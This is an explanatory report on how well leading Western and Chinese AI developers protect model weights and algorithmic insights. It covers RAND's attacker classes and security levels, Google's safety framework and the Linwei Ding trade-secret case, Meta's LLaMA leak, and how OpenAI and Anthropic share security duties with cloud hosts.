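# How well the leading Western and Chinese AI developers are protected: differences in security resources

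## What is being protected, from whom, and how protection is measured

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable or at most about a year behind them. In the West they include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other internet companies and startups. All of them have things that criminals, competitors and foreign governments might want to steal, and they differ widely in how much they can spend to prevent theft. A developer's security resourcing is the staff, money, tools and infrastructure it can use for security, whether its own, a parent company's or a supplier's. Its protection is how hard it would be for a given attacker to steal from it. Most public facts are about either resourcing or protection, but not both.

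### What an attacker could take

The most valuable single object to protect is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model on. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

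Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of insights with the theft of model weights. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Insights are also much easier to steal, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and a good idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation.

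User data (conversations, uploaded documents, account details) is mostly held in the application layer, meaning the websites, databases, programming interfaces, logs and keys around a model. An attacker may also want only to use the model without permission. An API key, the secret string that lets a program use a company's service, is enough for that. Someone with ordinary access can also train another model on the model's answers. This practice, known as distillation, copies part of the original's ability without any file leaving the developer's servers, and RAND counts it as a way of stealing a model.

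A developer can cancel a leaked API key within minutes but has no way to revoke stolen weights. Even if the thief returned the file, he could keep a copy and run it on machines the developer cannot monitor or shut down. Safety training offers little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that organizations holding a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behavior. Someone who steals the weights can do the same.

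RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a language model from Meta in early 2023, and the second was one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. RAND kept a vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

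The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less guarded server. The other five are physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, AI-specific attacks such as distillation, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing a spy among the job applicants. Some attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

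RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each class sets an upper limit on the capacity of a single operation.

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
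| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

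Besides larger budgets, OC4 and OC5 attackers have state resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND placed insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because it judged that defending against the two costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but he already has access.

To decide which defenses each level should include, the experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defense against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3 but above 1 for states, so a company that considers only criminals can overlook them.

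The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly the security a company gets by using a modern cloud provider, multifactor authentication and regular updates. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, and outsiders review the company's security, but the threat model still leaves out insiders. SL3 adds an insider threat program and requires staff to access the weights through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the developer no longer relies on software alone and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, even an attacker with complete control of the software would need 23 days of uninterrupted transfer to copy them, which gives the defenders that long to notice. SL5 cuts the weights off from outside networks, except where the developer needs them in production,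 and calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

Strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. If a developer has excellent encryption but keeps a spare copy of the model weights on a neglected server, the weights are, for practical purposes, only as secure as that server.

The scale is least reliable at its top levels, where the stakes are highest. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also mostly assumes that a state trying to steal weights is foreign. It expects weights to be significantly harder to secure than the levels imply in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organizations within their own borders.

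### Standards since 2024

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, is much closer to a checklist for security teams than RAND's 2024 benchmarks, which RAND described as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The 2026 paper sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors, with organized crime and insiders as the adversaries. RAND adapted the controls from a catalog that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal systems, and expects a developer to be able to put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. If that is right, a frontier developer that still falls short of SL3 a year from now will have little basis for blaming a lack of guidance.

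SL5 is much further off. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the AI companies, government specialists and data center operators, published a first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what takes years to prepare, namely buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The design puts research and training on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails, and any larger transfer must travel on encrypted disks.

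The paper acknowledges that this last rule could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, or would need the government's help.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer could now reach it with proven technology in a purpose-built data center that only runs finished models. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A government could accept those restrictions for an emergency service, but they are a poor fit for a company with millions of customers and researchers who change the model every week. The newer finding therefore narrows the older one without overturning it, since a finished model may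 be defensible at SL5 well before the organization that trains models is.

### Why resources and protection differ

The developer with the largest security team does not necessarily have the best-protected weights, because that team may be guarding a large and exposed company while a smaller team elsewhere guards a single well-isolated cluster. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

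An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose Alder and Birch hold equally capable models. Alder has 600 security staff, and 900 of its researchers and engineers can read the weights. Birch has 15 security staff and lets 12 people read them, all on one cluster. Suppose also that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of falling to a bribe, a threat or a stolen login, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is then

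- Alder: 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59 percent
- Birch: 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2 percent

If Alder's bigger security team cuts the risk per person to a tenth, Alder's figure falls to about 8.6 percent, still seven times Birch's. One compromised person does not necessarily lead to stolen weights, and Alder may be better at detecting theft. Still, the number of people with access affects this result more than the size of the security team does. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

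The example's conclusion reverses when the attacker is an OC4 operation. Birch then needs people who have dealt with foreign intelligence services before and who can find unknown flaws in the software it runs, and RAND lists both among the requirements of SL4. Fifteen people are unlikely to cover that along with everything else. Birch might rent some of what it lacks from a cloud company, but it would then have to trust that company too. Resources therefore seem to matter most as a limit on the level a developer could reach, and are a weak guide to how far below that limit it actually is.

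### What public evidence can show

Outsiders have to judge all this from a few kinds of evidence, each with its own bias.

Company filings are evidence about resources. A listed company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, must publish accounts, which show how much money it has available for security. Company-wide figures do not, however, show how much is spent on protecting the weights of one model.

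Developers' own claims are more specific and harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such efforts remain voluntary. A framework is good evidence of what a developer intends, but commitments change, and a company may do better or worse than it promises. Some commitments are also modest. Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, reviewed leading developers' security commitments in 2025 and found, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. That level would leave crime syndicates and insiders unaddressed. Outside ratings put developers on a common scale, but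 ratings based on published documents assess those documents rather than the security in place.

Incidents are the only one of these kinds of evidence that shows protection failing in practice. A leaked key or an open database proves that a particular control was missing at the time. It is evidence about the security of the weights only to the extent that the exposed system and the one holding the weights have something in common, and often they share little. A clean record proves even less, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running state intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Incident records can also make a careful developer look worse than a careless one, because a developer with good monitoring will find, and may report, intrusions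 that the other never notices.

Direct tests would be better than any of this because their results would bear on protection itself. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team to attempt the theft, with substantial funding and access to the developer's designs and code. But a developer has an obvious reason not to publish details of how such a team got in.

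## Google DeepMind and Google's security organization

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. It can use the security organization that Google already runs for Search, Gmail, Android and its cloud business, and Gemini shares Google's security infrastructure. DeepMind probably has access to more security resources than any other Western frontier developer, but it is harder to establish how much of that protects Gemini's weights.

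### What Google provides

Google's central Privacy, Safety and Security engineering team builds the technology that the company's products share for detecting attacks, stopping abuse and protecting identities and data, according to US Congress' *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google*, a biography of the man who led the team. Google Cloud, the division that rents computing to other companies, also has its own security engineers. Mulholland (2025) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that they work inside product teams and look for possible attacks while a product is still being designed. Google Cloud researchers also attack the company's own cloud, combining several flaws into a route an outsider might take. Another team, Project Zero, looks for flaws in other companies' software and reports them to those companies.

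Google also owns much of the hardware. It trains its large models in its own data centers, partly on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs itself.

A reliable current figure for the size of Google's security staff is hard to find. An undated Google white paper put the company's full-time security and privacy staff at more than 550, but that count is probably about a decade out of date. The paper dates from 2014 or later, because it mentions POODLE, a flaw in web encryption that Google researchers published that year. Mulholland gives no figure for his own team.

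Google's two largest security purchases brought in many more people, most of whom sell security to others. In September 2022 Google bought Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and tracks the groups behind them. Google (2022) described Mandiant's staff, spread over 22 countries, as helping other organizations prepare for and respond to attacks. In March 2026 Google finished buying Wiz, which makes software for securing cloud systems and whose researchers found DeepSeek's exposed database. SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026) reports prices of $5.4 billion for Mandiant and $32 billion for Wiz, and a Wiz staff of 1,800. Wiz will still serve customers of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds.

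Adding Wiz's 1,800 people to the old count of 550 would therefore give a meaningless total. Google can call in Mandiant's investigators or run Wiz's software on its own systems, and presumably does at least one of these. But the $37.4 billion it paid for the two companies mainly reflects Alphabet's wealth and what it expects to earn by selling security.

### How an attempted theft might go

A well-funded foreign group that tricked a DeepMind engineer into typing his password on a fake login page could not reach the weights of an unreleased Gemini model with the password alone. Google requires a second proof of identity at login and admits only devices that it has identified and authenticated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The group would therefore need control of the engineer's laptop.

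To get it, the group could exploit a flaw in his browser or operating system. Project Zero makes this harder, because every flaw its researchers report and the maker repairs is one fewer for an attacker to use. But it cannot find them all, and attackers in OC5, the most capable class in RAND's ranking, can find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about.

The group has to get from the laptop to the servers that hold the weights. Google's security engineers try to find and close such routes in advance, such as a neglected internal service with more permissions than it needs. Google also limits sensitive information to employees whose work requires it. This control protects the weights only if the engineer has no permission to read them, in which case the group has to find another victim.

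The group might try to enter through a supplier instead. A developer that rents its servers has to trust the cloud provider's staff and software. Google avoids relying on a cloud provider by running its own data centers, although it still buys graphics processors (GPUs) from another company and has to trust its own data center staff. Google's in-house chips add little protection, because a thief with enough engineering skill could adapt stolen weights to other hardware.

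The next step is copying the data. Google's data loss prevention system monitors and logs certain transfers into and out of its network, and several terabytes leaving an engineer's laptop should stand out. But to stop the copying, a person or an automatic rule has to act on the log entry while the transfer is still running.

Threat intelligence and incident response help once the group is inside. Mandiant's staff see break-ins at many organizations, so they may recognize the group's tools or servers from an earlier case and force the group out. This protects the weights only if it happens before the group finishes copying them.

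In this example, Google's security is strongest against an outsider who is still trying to get in and weakest against someone who already has permission to read the weights. The example may overstate Google's security, because many of its descriptions of controls come from prosecutors, who had to show that Google took reasonable measures to keep its secrets.

### The levels Google has set for its weights

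Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how much security the company considers enough. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that version 3.1, dated April 17, was still the newest edition in late September. The framework defines "critical capability levels" as model abilities that could contribute to severe harm without precautions. For each one, Google recommends a level of security for the model's weights, using RAND's scale plus a level of its own, SL2+.

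| Ability of the model | Recommended level | Google's argument about going higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helps groups with low or medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | SL2+ | Such groups are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
| Gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defenses and social adaptation can limit the harm |
| Can change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale (exploratory) | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
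| Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 | The gain comes from whole systems and workflows more than from the weights |
| Can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google | SL4 | The danger justifies exceptional security, but the whole field must adopt it |

SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier editions recommended plain SL2 for these dangers, which left insiders out, so the change partly addresses Nevo's 2025 criticism.

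Google's SL2+ is still some way short of SL3, even though insiders and organized crime are the adversaries RAND designed SL3 to stop. Google lists measures that SL2+ "may include", and says that it follows RAND's goals and principles rather than RAND's concrete measures. It mentions measures against "unilateral access", meaning one person reaching the weights without anyone else's approval, only when it describes SL3. A model could therefore meet Google's SL2+ while a single employee could still read its weights alone.

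Google's newest model probably does not trigger the two higher levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI now automates some parts of the work. An earlier model crossed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning set slightly below the critical level, but did not cross the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary.

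Even where Google recommends a security level, it does not commit to reaching it. Under its rules, a dangerous model's security is acceptable if the weights have the recommended protection, or if Google judges by other means that the protection is adequate. For example, it may judge so because its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities", or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

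Four developers might have equally capable models protected at SL2, SL2, SL3 and SL4. If all four had adopted this clause, the two with stronger security could drop to SL2 and still call their security adequate compared with the others'. Google does not specify whether it would compare itself with the best protected model, the average or the worst. If one of the comparable models were open-weight, its weights would have no protection against copying.

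A reasonable argument for the clause is that locking up a model does little to keep its dangerous abilities from criminals if anyone can download another model with the same abilities. Google itself makes this point, saying that the recommended levels are of limited use unless the whole field applies them. The argument is weaker when the other model is only badly guarded, because perhaps nobody has stolen it yet. Google also has little way of knowing how well its competitors protect their weights and would have to rely largely on what they publish. Two companies could each cite the other's published standard without either having checked the other's actual security.

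Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had used the clause. A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomed SL2+ in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) but found the new governance section thin. In that section, Google says it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. It does not say who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree, and it promises to consult outside experts only "as needed".

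### Why a rich company stops there

The reason Google gives is "costs to innovation", and it uses some version of this phrase for every ability in the table except the one concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At higher security levels, researchers have to wait for approvals or work through narrow interfaces. Lack of money is an unlikely reason, since Alphabet could pay for much more security than SL2+ requires, but hiring more security engineers only partly makes up for the lost time.

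Isolating the machines that hold model weights may even be harder at Google than at a small developer. Google uses Gemini to answer questions in Search and to write advertising copy, so many products need a connection to those machines. Isolating all of them is harder than isolating one research cluster.

Google's reasoning about weapons is less convincing. The small groups that would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to break into Google, but they would only have to download the weights if a criminal syndicate or an insider stole them and then sold or published them. Google acknowledges in the same passage that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

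Regulation may also encourage modest promises. According to the GovAI review, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with California's and the European Union's AI rules, while Google apparently did not. If Google's framework also serves as its compliance document, regulators could hold the company to the security levels in it, which would give Google a reason to promise less than it delivers. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. That fits this explanation, but outsiders cannot verify it.

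### The disadvantages of size

Google provides DeepMind's security but also exposes it to more people and systems. It runs some of the world's most widely used websites and apps, and attackers have reasons unrelated to AI to break into Google. Its cloud business leases other companies, including Anthropic, the same kind of supercomputing power that DeepMind uses. Google also has to secure each connection between these businesses and the machines that hold Gemini.

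Access is a larger problem for documents than for weights. At Ding's trial, the defense argued that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents he took, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported. The defense was seeking an acquittal, and prosecutors said access was restricted to employees whose duties required it. But if the defense was even roughly right, good hiring would not have been enough to prevent theft. Suppose only one employee in 100,000 would steal such a document in a given year. Among 160,000 people, the chance of at least one theft that year is then 1 − 0.99999^160,000, or about 80 percent.

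Google has not published how many people can read the Gemini weights. The number is presumably far smaller.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centers, and his job gave him access to confidential material about the hardware and the software that managed it. On May 21, 2022, he began uploading that material to a personal Google Cloud account and continued for nearly a year.

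He copied text from internal files into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. According to prosecutors, this helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised the number to more than 1,000 in February 2025. At trial, prosecutors focused on 105 documents totaling more than 2,000 pages.

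According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described how Google builds AI supercomputers. They included the design of its TPUs, GPU systems, custom networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges did not concern model weights. A government expert testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

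In June 2022 a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in investor meetings there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He later circulated a document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office.

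Google had controls that should have caught some of this. Its systems logged file transfers, limited network access for employees traveling to China, and compared where people logged in with where they used their badges. Yet Google did not confront Ding until December 2023, after its monitoring detected that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2. On December 8 Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

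Ding resigned on December 26, 2023. Three days later, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. They locked his laptop, went through his past network activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. Camera footage from the entrance revealed the trick with the badge. The FBI searched for evidence on January 6, 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

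In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret counts stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

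The theft's lack of sophistication matters more to an assessment of Google's security than the legal outcome. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding needed no unknown software flaw and no help from an intelligence service. Google's investigators had a clear reason to search his older activity on December 8, when they caught him with the second set of files, but they found the first set only after the tip three weeks later. More logging would not have fixed this, because Google had already recorded the evidence against him.

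The case is much weaker evidence about the security of model weights. Ding copied text through a note-taking application, which would not work for terabytes of weights. Google may also restrict the weights far more tightly than these documents. The uploads took place in 2022 and 2023, well before Google adopted SL2+ with its insider risk teams. However, that standard covers model weights and contains no commitment on chip designs or training methods, the kind of knowledge Ding took.

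### Meta

Meta is another developer inside a large internet company, with its own data centers and a security staff that protects billions of user accounts. The first of the two leaks that RAND counted involved Meta's LLaMA language model. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. The leak didn't require a break-in to Meta's servers, because the company had already sent the weights to people outside its control.

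Meta later published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so its security staff no longer had to keep those weights secret. For models whose weights Meta does not release, its position is closer to Google's. It can spread the cost of security over a very large business, and it has many employees and products to secure.

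## OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies that host their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company like Google. They train and run most of their models on computers that belong to other companies, mainly Microsoft and Amazon, which therefore handle part of the security around the model weights. Under this arrangement, which cloud providers call shared responsibility, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it runs there.

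### Who secures which layer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shares responsibility for securing rented servers with its customers. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS secures the virtualization layer (the software that splits one physical server into several virtual machines) and everything beneath it. The customer secures the operating system inside its virtual machines and everything above it. Microsoft divides responsibility for its Azure cloud in nearly the same way. The table applies these standard terms to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose actual contracts are mostly confidential and may differ in places.

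| Layer | OpenAI on Azure | Anthropic on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Hardware | Microsoft | Amazon, which also designs some of the chips |
| Virtualization | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Network | Microsoft secures the cables and switches; OpenAI sets the firewall rules | Amazon secures the cables and switches; Anthropic sets the firewall rules |
| Identity | Microsoft runs the login system; OpenAI decides who may open what | Amazon runs the login system; Anthropic decides who may open what |
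| Software | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Staff devices | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Suppliers | Microsoft for servers and chips; OpenAI for its software and contractors | Amazon for servers and chips; Anthropic for its software and contractors |

Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) lists physical security as the only duty that falls wholly on the cloud provider. Several customers may share a server, and a program that escaped from its virtual machine could read another customer's memory. Only the provider can repair a flaw in the virtualization layer. A developer that uses whole servers for training doesn't share them with other customers, which removes much of this danger.

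Responsibility for logins and permissions is harder to divide. Microsoft runs the system that checks logins and issues access tokens, the digital passes that programs accept as proof of who someone is. OpenAI decides whether its staff need a second proof of identity and which files each person can open. A mistake by either company can let an attacker in, and OpenAI cannot correct Microsoft's mistakes.

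The cloud provider can do little to secure the developer's staff and offices. If a researcher with permission to read the weights takes a bribe, Amazon cannot tell from his login. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing that people might seek jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amazon does not vet Anthropic's job applicants or look after Anthropic's offices, which the company said it would sweep for hidden surveillance devices, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported.

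Public promises have mostly not reflected this division. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google gave the White House the same commitment to protect model weights, although some of them host the others' models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 about how they kept it. The average score for weight security was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, though some may have withheld details for security reasons. The paper also recommends that future commitments specify which layer of the supply chain they apply to. Otherwise, a developer and its host can both promise to protect the same weights without settling which of them is responsible for what.

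### Where the models run in late 2026

Azure was once OpenAI's only cloud. It remains the primary one under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in April (Microsoft, 2026), but OpenAI may serve its products from any provider. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had agreements with AWS and Google Cloud by then. Oracle and OpenAI are developing another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity at several US sites.

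OpenAI also tried to build its own data centers in 2025 but could not borrow on competitive terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. It settled for designing a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, that SB Energy builds and operates. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank both hold stakes in SB Energy. OpenAI decides how the chips are grouped and connected, so it could build in some protections that a tenant normally cannot choose, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave a cluster. SB Energy's staff would still run the building.

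TensorWave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, will also begin supplying OpenAI in 2027. It agreed in November 2026 to provide 457 megawatts of capacity at several US sites. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this capacity will serve only OpenAI.

OpenAI has promised the towns around its future data centers that it will publish construction plans before building starts and ask local officials to keep only narrow categories of information confidential, including "legitimate security information", according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. A foreign intelligence service could probably find a one-gigawatt campus without these plans, so publishing them adds little risk as long as they leave out the internal layout.

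Anthropic rents computing power from the three largest cloud companies. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. When it signed the Amazon deal in April 2026, it called AWS its primary provider for training and for "mission-critical workloads". It also rents Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

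Anthropic's most unusual host is SpaceX, which now includes the rival developer xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 GPUs that xAI had built to train Grok. Anthropic uses it to run Claude for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Whenever Claude runs there, its weights must be present, at least in memory, in a building that a competitor operates. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said it would work only in countries where the supply chain for its "hardware, networking, and facilities" would be secure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. Anthropic did not explain how it would keep SpaceX's staff away from the servers.

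Anthropic is also moving to get computing capacity from outside the cloud companies, through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners supply the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centers, and Anthropic leases the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The plan is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on suppliers that compete with it. But Anthropic would presumably take over work that a cloud company now does, such as securing the virtualization layer, the internal network and the low-level software on each server.

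### More providers, more copies

Using several clouds protects a developer against an outage, a price increase or a dispute with one supplier. If Azure fails, for example, OpenAI can keep serving customers from Oracle. But storing the weights with more providers also makes them harder to keep secret, because a thief needs only one copy and can take it from whichever provider guards it worst.

Suppose three large providers each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of having their copy of a model stolen, and a fourth, weaker one has a 2 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 2.3 percent. Dropping a large provider hardly changes that figure, while dropping the weak one cuts it to 0.3 percent. The number of providers matters less than the security of the worst one. Real risks are not fully independent, since the same stolen employee login might give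 a thief access to all four.

A developer can limit the damage by, for example, keeping an unreleased model in one or two well-guarded clusters and sending only released models to the rest. This is harder for Anthropic, which manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over four families of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Sharing scarce chips this way uses them efficiently, but it encourages the company to keep the weights wherever there is spare capacity. Anthropic has not published which models it keeps at which sites.

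The limit on outgoing data that RAND recommends for SL4 would slow the developer's own transfers of weights to a new data center as much as it would slow a thief. The developer would have to move the weights on encrypted disks or give the limit an exception that an attacker could look for.

Some copies of a model are outside its developer's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and those sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its platform for AI models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its staff operate and the model's developer cannot enter. Amazon secures the software and access permissions for those copies as well as the building, so the division in the table does not apply to them. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure service,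 and it has a license to them through 2032, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI cannot decide who at Microsoft works on those copies.

Copies of model weights can also remain on a provider's disks after a contract ends. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement. Anthropic would then have to make sure no weights remained on the disks it returned to a competitor. Encryption makes this manageable, because deleting the key makes any forgotten copy useless.

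### What the hardware can protect

Cloud companies offer ways to protect a customer's data from the cloud company itself. Amazon's main one is the Nitro System, the design behind its newer servers. Nitro moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards with their own security chip. Amazon says that with this design, its employees have no way to log in to a server running a customer's virtual machine or read that virtual machine's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim.

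Microsoft and others also sell "confidential" virtual machines. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the server can then read them from memory. In a confidential machine, the processor also encrypts the memory, with a key that the virtualization software cannot read. Azure offers this with processors from AMD and Intel, and since 2024 with Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

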